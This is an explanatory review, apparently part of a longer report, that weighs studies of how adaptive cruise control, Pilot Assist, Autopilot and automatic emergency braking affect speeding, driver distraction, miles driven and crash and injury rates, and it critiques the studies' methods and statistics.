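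In *Characterizing driver speeding behavior when using partial-automation in real-world driving*, Haus, Gershon and colleagues analyzed 3,413 speeding episodes from 15 people who drove a Volvo S90 for a month, counting only speeds at least 5 mph over the limit. They used a statistical method to group similar episodes and found four types, both for driving by hand and for driving with ACC or Pilot Assist.

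| Type of speeding | Typical episode | Difference with assistance on |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Under 17 seconds, less than 6 mph over | 7.6 seconds longer |
| Moderate | 27 seconds by hand, 7 to 8 mph over | About twice as long |
| Elevated | Longer and faster than moderate | Less common: 14% of episodes, against 24% by hand |
| Extended | More than four times as long as elevated | More common, but 1.7 mph slower on average, with peaks 4.5 mph lower |

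The lower speeds with assistance seem to conflict with the higher averages that Monfort and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies defined speeding differently. Monfort and colleagues counted a driver who briefly drifted 2 mph over the limit as speeding, which pulls down their average for driving by hand. Haus and colleagues ignored such moments. Both teams used data from the same MIT program and the same model of Volvo, so some drivers probably took part in both studies.

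Under the power model, a steadier speed is only slightly safer. If one driver holds 73 mph and another spends half the time at 68 mph and half at 78, both average 73 mph, but with an exponent of 4, the second driver's risk of a fatal crash is about 3 percent higher.

### Less speeding and longer gaps in other studies

Other studies have found less extra speeding with ACC, or none. In the mid-1990s, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration logged 35,000 test miles with ACC and reported "some elevation" in speeds, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Drivers Are 24% More Likely To Speed When Using Adaptive Cruise Control*. But later field tests of early ACC systems found no effect on average speed or compliance with speed limits, according to a review in Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022), *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal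 vehicle*.

Association for Psychological Science's *Cruise Control May Prevent Speeding, But Slow Reaction Times* describes a simulator experiment by Vollrath, Schleicher and Gelau with 21 drivers. They drove about 5 to 10 km/h slower with ordinary cruise control or adaptive cruise control (ACC) than without either system. The experimenters told them to use the systems as often as possible, so they were less able to save them for easy stretches. But the experimenters also told them to drive safely, which may have led them to set a lawful speed. With the systems on, drivers took around 5 seconds longer to react when they had to slow down for hazards such as sharp curves. They also drove much faster in fog when they had ACC.

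Varotto and colleagues tested newer systems on Dutch motorways. They analyzed the driving of ten men in leased BMWs or Teslas, who drove by hand for a month and then for two months with ACC and lane centering available whenever they liked. The researchers divided the driving into ten-second intervals and selected 4,537 in which the driver was following another vehicle within the speed limit. In 200 cases, the driver was speeding in the next interval. After the researchers adjusted for speed, acceleration and other conditions, the odds of speeding in the next interval were about 57 percent lower with ACC on than when driving by hand, though they rose the longer ACC stayed on.

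This result is weaker evidence against the Boston findings than it looks. Varotto and colleagues measured how often drivers started to speed, and a driver who sets ACC to 7 mph over the limit starts only once. They also kept only stretches of more than 20 seconds in which the set speed did not change. That excluded the moments when drivers raised the set speed, which is the usual way to begin speeding with ACC. Every stretch also had a vehicle ahead, which often limits speed. Part of the difference could still be real, because the Dutch cars let drivers match the set speed directly to the speed limit the car detected, which makes obeying it easier.

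The evidence that ACC lengthens gaps is stronger. Varotto and colleagues also tracked how often gaps shrank from more than one second to less. With ACC on, the odds of this were about 93 percent lower in one brand of car and 57 percent lower in the other. Four of the earlier field studies in their review also found fewer short gaps with ACC. This is partly because most ACC systems don't let drivers choose a gap shorter than one second.

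The evidence on following gaps is also mixed. Varotto and colleagues cite one study that found shorter typical gaps with ACC in normal driving. Another study, with 12 drivers in a prototype car, found gaps under one second one-seventh as often, but more sudden braking and more conflicts with other vehicles. The benefit can also disappear when the driver takes over. In one earlier experiment, the share of events with a gap under one second rose from 32 percent in the ten seconds before drivers switched ACC off to 65 percent in the ten seconds after.

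### Do drivers switch it on where they would speed anyway?

In these road studies, drivers chose when to use assistance during ordinary trips. If they turn on ACC when the road is open, they may speed more with it because of the open road rather than because of ACC. Suppose, hypothetically, that ACC has no effect on speed and that people exceed the limit 95 percent of the time on open stretches and 65 percent of the time on busier ones. If they use ACC only on open stretches, and 40 percent of their driving by hand is also on open stretches, they exceed the limit 95 percent of the time with ACC and 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 65 = 77 percent of the time by hand, which matches the Boston figures.

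Drivers choose when to turn on partial automation. Research that Varotto and colleagues cite found that people used it more on interstates, in light or medium traffic and in clear weather. Drivers who seldom used it turned it on only at higher speeds and on longer trips. Gershon and colleagues accept that the extra speeding "may or may not be a result" of the automation.

Monfort and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways. Cars on the busier stretches in the example would then have to be traveling close to the limit or faster, which makes a 30-point difference between stretches less likely. But they defined free flow by the car's speed rather than by the traffic around it. Driving by hand could still include more merging, more exits and more time in the slow lane.

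Drivers' choices about when to use ACC can also hide its effect on speeding. A driver in a hurry may take over to pass other cars, so the fastest driving counts as driving by hand. In the Dutch data, the odds of starting to speed were about 13 times as high when drivers overrode ACC with the gas pedal as when they drove by hand. Haus and colleagues likewise found more elevated speeding when people drove by hand.

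A better test would disable ACC on randomly chosen days and compare all driving on both kinds of day, whether or not people used ACC when it was available. The Dutch design came closest, since each driver spent a month without assistance. But that month always came first, so the season or growing familiarity with the car could have affected the comparison. We know from the Boston figures that people speed more while ACC is on, but we would need a randomized trial to know how much less they would speed without it. ACC probably does increase speeding, because a car that holds a set speed doesn't drift back below the limit as a human driver does.

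### Attention during a month with Pilot Assist

IIHS and MIT also lent people cars to study their attention. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) counted drivers as disengaged if they looked at and handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. The trial began with 20 volunteers, ten in the Range Rover and ten in the Volvo. IIHS initially announced that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start. It also said that drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as without it.

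The researchers then found errors in how they had coded the Volvo videos. They recoded all the footage and dropped the Range Rover data, which had not gone through the same checks. That left ten drivers. The correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) raised the two figures to more than 3 times and 17 times.

A later paper, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), shows how little driving these numbers are based on. It covers the same ten people, now called group A, and 19 more who drove the same two Volvos after software updates. Group B drove after an update that kept the automated steering active more of the time. Group C drove after a second update, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. Analysts used video to record when drivers used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or handled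 objects. The table gives the share of highway time that drivers spent on these distractions. In each cell, the first figure is for the first two weeks and the second is for the last two.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist on, whole group | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |
| Distracted, driving by hand | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |
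| Distracted, with Pilot Assist | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |

In groups A and B, drivers using Pilot Assist were at first less distracted than when driving by hand, and later more distracted. This fits the idea that people relax as they come to trust the system. But in the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of only an hour. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of that hour, or less than four minutes. The figure of 17 comes from those minutes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 88. In the 2024 analysis, the figure compares Pilot Assist with driving by hand in the same two weeks, although the correction states that the comparison is with the start of the trial. Compared with the start, the increase was about tenfold.

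Group B's results are just as fragile. The odds of its drivers eating, grooming or doing similar activities with Pilot Assist were about 23 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two. These activities took up about nine of the group's 36 minutes with the system, so one or two people could account for most of them. The group used electronics less with Pilot Assist than it had at the start, and hardly ever took both hands off the wheel.

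Group C provides most of the data, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist, but those data do not show distraction growing with experience. From the beginning, its drivers were distracted almost a third of the time when using Pilot Assist, about twice as much as when driving manually. After the researchers allowed for repeated observations of the same people, this difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. Besides using different software, group C received training that stressed the benefits of the systems, while the training for groups A and B stressed their limits. Group C also drove more than twice as many highway hours as either of the other groups.

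With ACC alone, the direction of the results varied by group. One person in group C, who sometimes steered with a leg, accounted for 87 percent of that group's hands-free driving with ACC in the last two weeks.

Selection could also affect the distraction figures, since a driver may turn on Pilot Assist on an empty road and then start eating. The figures also don't measure how dangerous each distraction is. Reagan and colleagues thought that, all else equal, looking away should be safer while the car handles speed and steering than while driving by hand, but nobody had demonstrated this. Extra distraction could outweigh any such advantage, especially if the system fails while the driver is looking away.

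### Owners and borrowers

People who borrow a car with driver assistance may behave differently from owners who have used it for months. AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) compares the two groups, using earlier studies from Virginia Tech. In one study, researchers followed 30 owners in their own cars for about a year. In the other, 120 people borrowed a car for four weeks, from a fleet of only ten cars described in NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*. In both studies, analysts watched short video samples of driving with ACC and automated steering both on, and with the systems available but off.

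Owners were more distracted with the systems on. Their odds of doing something else at the wheel were 50 percent higher, and their odds of doing something that needed their eyes or hands were 80 percent higher. They also looked away from the road more often and for longer. Borrowers, by contrast, were more distracted when driving by hand. But they were drowsier with the systems on, showing signs of drowsiness in 5.4 percent of samples, compared with 3.4 percent with the systems off.

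The Virginia Tech researchers suggested that borrowers were still in a "novelty" phase, in which people test a system and watch it closely. Groups A and B in the Volvo trial fit that account, but group C does not. Unlike the owners, the borrowers had also received detailed training, and the owners had chosen to buy cars with these features. Any of these differences could explain why borrowers and owners behaved differently.

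Speeding also changed in opposite directions for owners and borrowers. Owners were speeding in 11 percent of samples with the systems on and 17.5 percent with them off, while the figures for borrowers were 19 and 16 percent. The drop among owners doesn't fit the idea that long experience simply makes people bolder. Owners who looked away more may have slowed down to compensate, which would be consistent with Fuller's theory of task difficulty, or owners may have used the systems in steadier traffic. The Boston drivers were also borrowers, so their extra speeding may not apply to people who have owned such a car for a year.

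Virginia Tech also counted safety-critical events, such as near-crashes. Owners' rate of these events did not differ significantly with the systems on or off. Borrowers had a significantly higher rate with the systems on, possibly because they were testing what the car could do. Doing other things at the wheel did not significantly change the rate in either group. But owners had only 147 events and borrowers 54, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect.

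## Do convenience features change how much, and in what state, people drive?

Convenience features probably lead some people to drive more, but estimates of how much more are unreliable. The owner of the Nissan Rogue might start visiting the town forty miles away every week instead of every month. These features may also lead people to drive in worse conditions or when they are unfit to drive. With ProPILOT Assist to help, the owner might make the trip on a rainy night, or when too tired to drive safely. Researchers have measured mileage, but the evidence on bad conditions and unfit drivers comes mainly from surveys and anecdotes.

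### Do people with partial automation drive more miles?

The transportation institute at the University of California, Davis, reported on interviews with 36 Tesla owners (ITS-Davis, 2020). The owners found driving with Autopilot less stressful and less tiring, and they were more willing to take long trips and to drive in congestion. But electric cars are also cheap to run, which could explain some of the extra driving.

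Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021), in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, used a survey of 4,925 Californians with plug-in cars. They asked respondents who used driver assistance whether it had changed their travel and what they would do if they could no longer use it.

| | ACC only (340 people) | ACC and steering, other makes (312) | Tesla Autopilot (628) |
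|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more long-distance trips because of the system | 15% | 21% | 36% |
| Travels more locally because of the system | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Would probably take fewer long trips without it | 18% | 22% | 31% |
| Would probably change route to avoid congestion without it | 27% | 30% | 40% |

These answers depend on people's memories and on their ability to say why they travel. Odometer readings are more reliable, and an earlier Davis study found that frequent Autopilot users drove more miles a year than other Tesla owners. But someone with a long commute has more reason to pay for Autopilot than someone who mostly drives to the shops. Axios' *How partially automated vehicles could lead to more driving* (2018) raised this problem of self-selection and added that causation could also be reversed, if driving a lot makes people more comfortable with Autopilot.

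To reduce the problem, Hardman and colleagues used a method called propensity score matching to compare Tesla owners who had Autopilot with similar owners who did not, 724 people in all. They first estimated each person's probability of having Autopilot from 12 characteristics, including age, income, commute, type of neighborhood, access to free charging and how much the person liked the outdoors. Then they matched each person with the two people in the other group whose probabilities were closest, and compared their annual mileage.

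They estimated that average mileage would be 4,884 miles a year higher if every Tesla owner had Autopilot than if none did (95 percent confidence interval: 411 to 9,357). For owners who actually had Autopilot, the estimated increase was 4,680 miles, but the interval ran from a decrease of 1,125 to an increase of 10,485. The second estimate better reflects Autopilot's effect on its buyers, and it is consistent with no effect. Hardman, Chakraborty and Tal (2022) later estimated a similar increase, 4,059 to 4,971 miles, in *Estimating the travel demand impacts of semi automated vehicles*.

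Matching can only account for the characteristics that researchers include. The 12 in this analysis did not include the car's battery range or how many long trips the owner took before buying it. Someone who planned to drive across California every month might have paid for Autopilot for that reason, and the analysis could still have matched them with a neighbor who rarely left town.

The estimate also looks too large given the survey answers. If the average owner drove 4,680 extra miles a year, and all of those miles came from the 36 percent who reported more long-distance travel, each of them would have driven about 13,000 extra miles, roughly as much as many people drive in a year.

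### What happens when a household gets a chauffeur?

In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Cars*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for a week to simulate a car that needs no driver. Their mileage was substantially higher that week than in the weeks before and after. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*. Each household had a chauffeur for 60 hours a week; 34 households had one for one week and nine for two. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and could run errands in it alone. The household still paid for gas, tolls and parking.

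| Change during the chauffeur weeks | All trips | Without trips the chauffeur made alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | +60% | +33% |
| Number of trips, including walking and transit | +25% | +3% (not significant) |
| Trips of 20 miles or more | +75% | +50% |
| Trips after 6 pm | +20% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) |

The second column is the relevant one for partial automation, because a Tesla on Autopilot can't run errands without its owner. With a chauffeur, people made barely more trips, but they traveled farther and went by car more often. Their transit trips fell by about 70 percent.

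The study compared each household with itself, which avoids the problem that heavy drivers are more likely to buy automation. But the households were volunteers, and two-thirds of participants said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. About a third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week. The 60 percent increase drops to 44 percent without trips that began or ended outside the Sacramento region, some of which people may have taken because the chauffeur was a novelty. Participants also had reasons to travel less than they would with a real self-driving car. Some avoided late trips so they wouldn't inconvenience the chauffeur, and others disliked having private conversations in front of one.

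A chauffeur removes much more work than partial automation does, because the passenger can read, sleep or have a drink, while the owner of the Rogue has to keep watching the road. Partial automation should therefore increase travel by less, at least among similar people. The Autopilot users in the Davis survey had an average household income of $210,000, so the most similar households in Sacramento are the 13 with incomes above $150,000. They traveled 13 percent more miles with a chauffeur, excluding the chauffeur's solo trips. The Davis estimate of 4,884 extra miles a year would be a 13 percent increase only for someone who already drove about 38,000 miles a year. The Sacramento sample is very small, and a week is too short for anyone to take a job farther away, but the comparison suggests that self-selection inflated the Davis estimate.

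Even a smaller increase in driving would matter, but crashes would rise by a smaller percentage than miles because many of the extra miles would be on freeways. Based on the national figures given earlier, the crash rate on interstates is about 38 percent of the average for all roads. If someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on an average mix of roads adds 1,000 miles on interstates, expected crashes rise by about 4 percent rather than 10. With 4,884 extra interstate miles, they rise by about 19 percent, and partial automation would have to cut the crash rate on every road by about 16 percent to offset that. Interstate crashes also tend to happen at higher speeds, so counting crashes alone understates the added harm.

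### More driving at night, in bad weather or in traffic?

People in the Davis survey said they were likely to use their systems at night, less likely in rain or fog and very unlikely in snow. Autopilot users were more willing than others to use theirs in all of these conditions. These answers don't show whether people would have stayed at home without automation.

Autopilot users who were more willing to use it in any weather were slightly more likely to say that it had led them to take more long trips. *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled*, a policy brief by Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021), suggests that these drivers have more confidence in the system and may feel that it takes over more of the driving. If so, the people who add the most miles may also be the ones who trust automation most in difficult conditions. The link could also arise because people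 who travel a lot drive in more kinds of weather.

When the survey asked about congestion, 40 percent of Autopilot users said they would probably change their route without it, and 38 percent said they would probably change when they drive. Extra driving in congestion may not be very dangerous, because slow traffic makes severe crashes less likely. A driver who stays on a crowded freeway instead of cutting through residential streets may even be safer.

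Texas crash records provide some indirect evidence. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) covers every vehicle registered in the state from 2010 to 2018 and compares versions of the same model with and without driver assistance. Assistance reduced accidents, and the reduction did not vary detectably with weather, road condition or time of day. If assistance had led people to drive much more in the dark or the rain, we might expect a smaller reduction in those conditions. However, the systems could also work better in those conditions, which would mask the effect of the extra driving. The equipment also combined adaptive cruise control (ACC) with protective features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the result is only weak evidence about convenience features alone.

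### Tired and impaired drivers

The evidence that convenience features lead people to drive when they are unfit to is largely anecdotal. Streetsblog California's *Surprise! Even Partial Automation Is Encouraging Drivers Not to Pay Attention* (2020) reported, from the Davis interviews, that some Autopilot users napped at the wheel. This doesn't show that they set out tired because they had Autopilot, since they may have become sleepy on a trip they would have taken anyway.

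The Sacramento households mentioned traveling when tired or under the influence of alcohol as one reason a self-driving car would change their travel. Having a chauffeur drive them home in that state is sensible, but relying on partial automation is dangerous because the impaired person is still the driver. The survey answers show that people want to travel in this state, but not whether owners of partial automation do so. Individual crashes, including those the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates, can show that an impaired driver relied on automation, but not how many such drivers would otherwise have stayed off the road.

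In the Virginia Tech research described earlier, people who borrowed cars were drowsy more often with the systems on than off. Supervising the systems may make people sleepy, or people may turn the systems on when they are already sleepy. We can't tell from either explanation whether they would have taken the trip without the systems.

Convenience features may also help tired drivers. A nurse who has to drive home after a night shift may be safer with lane centering than without it. Suppose partial automation cuts the risk of each tired drive by 20 percent. If 100 tired people would have driven anyway, 25 additional tired drives would cancel the benefit, since 125 × 0.80 = 100. We don't know the actual reduction in risk or how many additional tired drives the features lead to. The Davis interviews suggest that drivers feel less tired with these features, but that doesn't show they can take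 over quickly.

Protective features can help a drowsy driver without making the drive easier. Maheshri and colleagues give the example of a lane departure warning that wakes the driver before the car leaves the road.

### What is the extra travel worth?

More driving can be a benefit even if it causes more crashes. Older participants in Sacramento increased their vehicle miles by 121 percent, or 101 percent excluding trips the chauffeur made alone, and went out more at night. Five of them had a condition or anxiety that limited their driving at night or on highways. One wrote to the researchers, "I've already gone to two places I would never have driven to."

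In another household, one person could not drive because of a disability and had relied on transit for every trip. The chauffeur halved their one-hour commute, and their travel for social activities rose from 74 to 156 miles a week.

We can weigh this benefit against the expected cost of crashes. In the hypothetical example from the first section, a driver lost an average of $600 over 10,000 miles, or 6 cents a mile. At that rate, the expected crash cost of a 100-mile trip to see a friend is $6, and many people would value the visit at more than that. The trip is harder to justify if the driver is exhausted, because a crash is more likely. It also matters who might be hurt, since a pedestrian hit by the car gets nothing from the visit.

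Partial automation offers less of this benefit than a chauffeur. It doesn't help people who can't drive, though it could help those who can but find it tiring or frightening. An older person who avoids highways at night might start using them with lane centering on, but would then have to take control in the conditions they had been avoiding.

### Does emergency braking lead people to drive more?

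AEB probably doesn't lead people to drive more, because it lowers only one cost of travel, the expected cost of crashes, which is already small. In an earlier example, AEB prevented 14.7 percent of all crashes. If the expected cost of crashes is 6 cents a mile, that would save about 88 cents on a 100-mile trip. Few people would take an extra trip because it cost 88 cents less, even if they knew about the saving. The most likely exceptions are nervous drivers who avoid busy roads because they are afraid of a collision.

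Maheshri and colleagues came close to testing this, using odometer readings for many of the cars in their study from the annual emissions tests that Texas requires in its 14 largest counties. They found no statistically significant effect of driver assistance on annual mileage. They wanted to know whether less driving could explain the fall in accidents, and they could rule out a decrease in mileage of more than 4 percent, but not an increase. Because their package of features included ACC, the result also would not isolate the effect of AEB.

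The data for a better test may already exist. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, pooled mileage for 8.6 million vehicles in *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). It used the mileage to calculate crash rates, not to test whether people drive more with automatic emergency braking (AEB). In the AEB analysis, equipped vehicles covered about 67 billion miles and unequipped vehicles about 24 billion, but the groups differed in size, so these totals don't show which group drove more per vehicle.

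PARTS found that AEB-equipped vehicles were rear-ended about 6 percent less often per mile than unequipped ones. If AEB led people to drive in more dangerous traffic, we would expect a higher rate instead. But the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis, and PARTS had no information on drivers' ages, the weather or the time of day for the miles driven.

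## How much harm do narrow protective features prevent?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. Pedestrian AEB and lane keeping assistance each prevent fewer than one in ten of the crashes they target, and lane departure warning has no clear effect on its own. Some warnings may lead people to speed more, but the estimated harm is small compared with the benefit of AEB.

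The best figures come from PARTS, the partnership that pooled the mileage data described earlier. In *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), PARTS matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Ten months later, in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), it used the same data to study injuries.

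### Estimating exposure from other crashes

Cars with AEB may cover more miles than cars without it, or be driven in heavier traffic, so a simple count of crashes would be misleading. In these two reports, PARTS therefore used quasi-induced exposure, a method that compares crashes the feature could prevent with control crashes it could not, in cars with and without the feature.

For AEB, the preventable crashes are those in which the car strikes the vehicle ahead. The control crashes are those in which another vehicle strikes the car from behind. A car's own AEB can't stop someone else from running into it, so the number of control crashes should depend mainly on how much time the car spends in traffic. The first report gives these counts:

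| | Struck the vehicle ahead | Another vehicle struck it from behind (control) | Striking crashes per 100 control crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 31.6 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 75.6 |

Dividing 31.6 by 75.6 gives an odds ratio of 0.42, which means 58 percent fewer striking crashes with AEB. If the cars with AEB had driven twice as far, both their counts would have roughly doubled and the ratio would have stayed the same.

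Even the cars without AEB struck other vehicles less often than other vehicles struck them, although every crash of this kind involves one striking and one struck vehicle. PARTS attributes this partly to its cars being newer than much of the traffic around them.

The raw figure of 58 percent is too high because AEB is more common in newer cars, which tend to crash less for other reasons. PARTS adjusted for model year, vehicle type, the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit and several other factors. These adjustments lowered the estimated reduction to 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48 to 50.

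PARTS had almost no cars from 2020 onward without AEB to compare with those that had it. It therefore measured how crash odds changed from one model year to the next among 2015–2019 cars without AEB, assumed that this trend continued, and subtracted it from the results for newer cars. If the trend changed after 2019, the estimates for newer cars are inaccurate. The shortage of comparison cars will get worse, since nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now have AEB, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

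The control crashes may not be perfectly neutral either. In the mileage study, other vehicles ran into AEB-equipped cars about 6 percent less often per mile. If that difference is real, quasi-induced exposure slightly understates the benefit of AEB. The rate of striking crashes per mile would then be 0.51 × 0.94, or 48 percent, of the rate without AEB, a reduction of 52 percent rather than 49.

The 49 percent figure already reflects some of the behavior discussed earlier. If drivers with AEB follow the car ahead more closely, they will strike it more often, which lowers the measured benefit. But the estimate does not include any crashes in which they drive faster and run off the road.

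### What AEB does to injuries

The second report repeats the analysis for crashes that caused at least a moderate injury and for those that caused a serious or fatal one. The table shows the reductions, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Feature | Crashes it targets | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Striking the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
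| Pedestrian AEB | Striking a person on foot, on a bicycle or similar | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2)* | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning alone | Running off the road, no other vehicle involved | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping assistance | Same | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping assistance and lane centering | Same | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

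*Only crashes with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others.

AEB reduces moderate or worse injuries more than it reduces crashes, probably because it slows the car even when it can't stop it in time. If AEB prevents 49.1 percent of crashes at every level of severity, 50.9 percent of the crashes that would have caused such an injury still happen. Only 44.7 percent still cause one, so AEB would have made about 12 percent of those remaining crashes milder. PARTS couldn't separate the crashes AEB prevented from those it made milder, so the true split may differ.

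The reduction for serious and fatal injuries is smaller, at 42 percent. PARTS suggests that many of these crashes involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB may not be able to handle. PARTS also tried to analyze deaths alone, but there were too few for a stable result.

AEB works better in newer cars. It prevented about 46 percent of striking crashes in 2015–2017 models and 52 percent in 2021–2023 models. The increase depends partly on the assumption about model years after 2019, but track tests also show improvement. In AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, compared with 51 percent for 2017 and 2018 models.

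Track tests seem to be a reasonable guide to what happens on the road. In one test by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a car going 45 mph approaches a target moving at 20 mph, and the driver does nothing. PARTS found that car models that failed this test prevented fewer real crashes.

AEB was less effective in the dark, on wet or curved roads, at intersections and for older drivers. It also helped less when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. Its effectiveness fell by about 4 percent for every extra 1,000 pounds of the car's rated weight. In a later study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, cars with AEB made up a larger share of striking crashes when the driver was older or the road was curved or wintry, which suggests some of the same limitations.

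### Pedestrian AEB

A 9 percent reduction is smaller and less certain than what AEB achieves against other cars. The raw counts in the first report imply a reduction of about 26 percent, so the statistical adjustment removed nearly two-thirds of the apparent benefit, compared with only about a sixth for ordinary AEB. A modest error in the adjustment could therefore change the pedestrian result substantially.

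But these crashes are much more dangerous. Among equipped cars in the second report, 30 percent of the recorded pedestrian and bicycle crashes caused a serious or fatal injury, compared with fewer than 1 percent of rear-end striking crashes. We can estimate how many crashes a feature prevented from the number that still happened:

crashes prevented = crashes that still happened × e/(1 − e)

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 1,064 serious or fatal striking crashes. Given the feature's effectiveness, it prevented about 764 more. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 1,268 serious or fatal crashes with people outside the car, and the same calculation suggests that feature prevented about 141. Pedestrian AEB is less than a quarter as effective in percentage terms, but it prevented almost a fifth as many serious or fatal crashes, even though fewer cars had it.

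Darkness may partly explain why pedestrian AEB doesn't do better. In AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering research, observed that most pedestrian deaths occur at night. He called recent improvements promising, but AAA's tests gave mixed results when the pedestrian wore high-visibility clothing, which roadside workers rely on. PARTS found no clear difference between day and night, though it may have had too few crashes to detect one.

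### Lane features and the off switch

Lane departure warning works only if the driver reacts. PARTS could not distinguish its effect from zero, and the confidence interval makes a reduction of more than about 5 percent in road departures overall unlikely. Lane keeping assistance steers the car itself, and cars with both features ran off the road 5.3 percent less often than cars with neither. IIHS likewise said in *Most small SUVs perform well in rear autobrake evaluation* that its research consistently finds technology that intervenes for the driver more effective than other kinds.

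Adding lane centering made no detectable difference. Road departures fell by 4.4 percent with it and 5.3 percent without it, and those with moderate or worse injuries fell by 10.6 percent with it and 9.2 percent without it. PARTS says the set with lane centering had the greatest and most consistent benefit, because it was the only one with a significant effect on serious and fatal crashes. But the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the lower end of the estimated reduction in serious and fatal crashes is less than 1 percent.

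The lane features may work better than these numbers suggest, because many drivers turn them off. PARTS knew which features each car was built with, but not whether they were on when the car crashed. It cites earlier research showing that drivers use lane keeping systems less than the other features in the study. If lane keeping assistance prevented 5.3 percent of crashes across all equipped cars but was on in only half of them, in line with the figure Cicchino cites, it prevented about 10.6 percent in the cars where it was on.

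This calculation assumes that people who turn the feature off are otherwise as likely to run off the road as people who leave it on. But they might be more confident drivers who take more risks, or they might drive on narrow country roads where the steering corrections are a nuisance. PARTS hopes to get data on whether features were on, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), an announcement from MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the partnership.

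Even 10.6 percent is far below the figure for AEB. Lane keeping assistance usually doesn't work at low speeds, and it needs lane markings that its sensors can detect. Its effect may also be harder to measure. Cars tend to run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits, while the control crashes happen mostly in traffic, so they are a poorer guide to exposure for lane features than for AEB.

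PARTS also left out sideswipes and head-on crashes between two vehicles, because police reports often don't show which one left its lane first. Lane keeping assistance might prevent some of those crashes too.

### Do warnings change how people drive?

Drivers notice warnings more often than they notice automatic emergency braking (AEB), so warnings may have more effect on behavior. Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025), in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, tested whether warnings affect speeding and hard braking, using sensor data that one large carmaker collected from its cars. The data covered 195,743 cars sold in 2018 and 2019, according to Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*. The researchers compared cars with and without the warnings, controlling for other equipment and driver characteristics.

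| | Blind spot detection | Lane departure and forward collision warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding events per day | 9.34% fewer | 5.34% more |
| Hard-braking events per day | 6.76% fewer | 5.65% more |
| Estimated effect on collisions, through speeding | 3.14% fewer | 1.66% loss of safety benefit |
| Estimated effect on collisions, through hard braking | 2.17% fewer | 1.71% loss of safety benefit |

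The differences grew over time. With each additional month, drivers with blind spot detection sped 0.40 percent less often, and drivers with lane departure and forward collision warnings sped 0.32 percent more often.

A loss of under 2 percent hardly matters for a feature as effective as AEB. On the least favorable reading, the extra speeding raises the number of all collisions by 1.66 percent. In the earlier break-even example, AEB prevented 14.7 percent of all crashes, and risk had to rise by about 17 percent to cancel that benefit. The extra speeding would account for about a tenth of that rise, or about a fifth if the whole estimate for hard braking is added.

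The benefit of lane departure warning is much smaller. PARTS's uncertain estimate is that it prevents 2 percent of single-car road-departure crashes. If those make up 10 percent of all crashes, the warning prevents 0.2 percent of all crashes, and a 1.66 percent increase in collisions would be about eight times as large. But Yang and colleagues estimated one effect for the two warnings together, so we don't know whether lane departure warning alone leads to any speeding.

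The speeding results are more informative than the hard-braking results. When a driver brakes hard after a forward collision warning, the warning may have just prevented a crash. Some of the additional hard braking could therefore be a sign that the feature works, so not all of it should be counted as harm.

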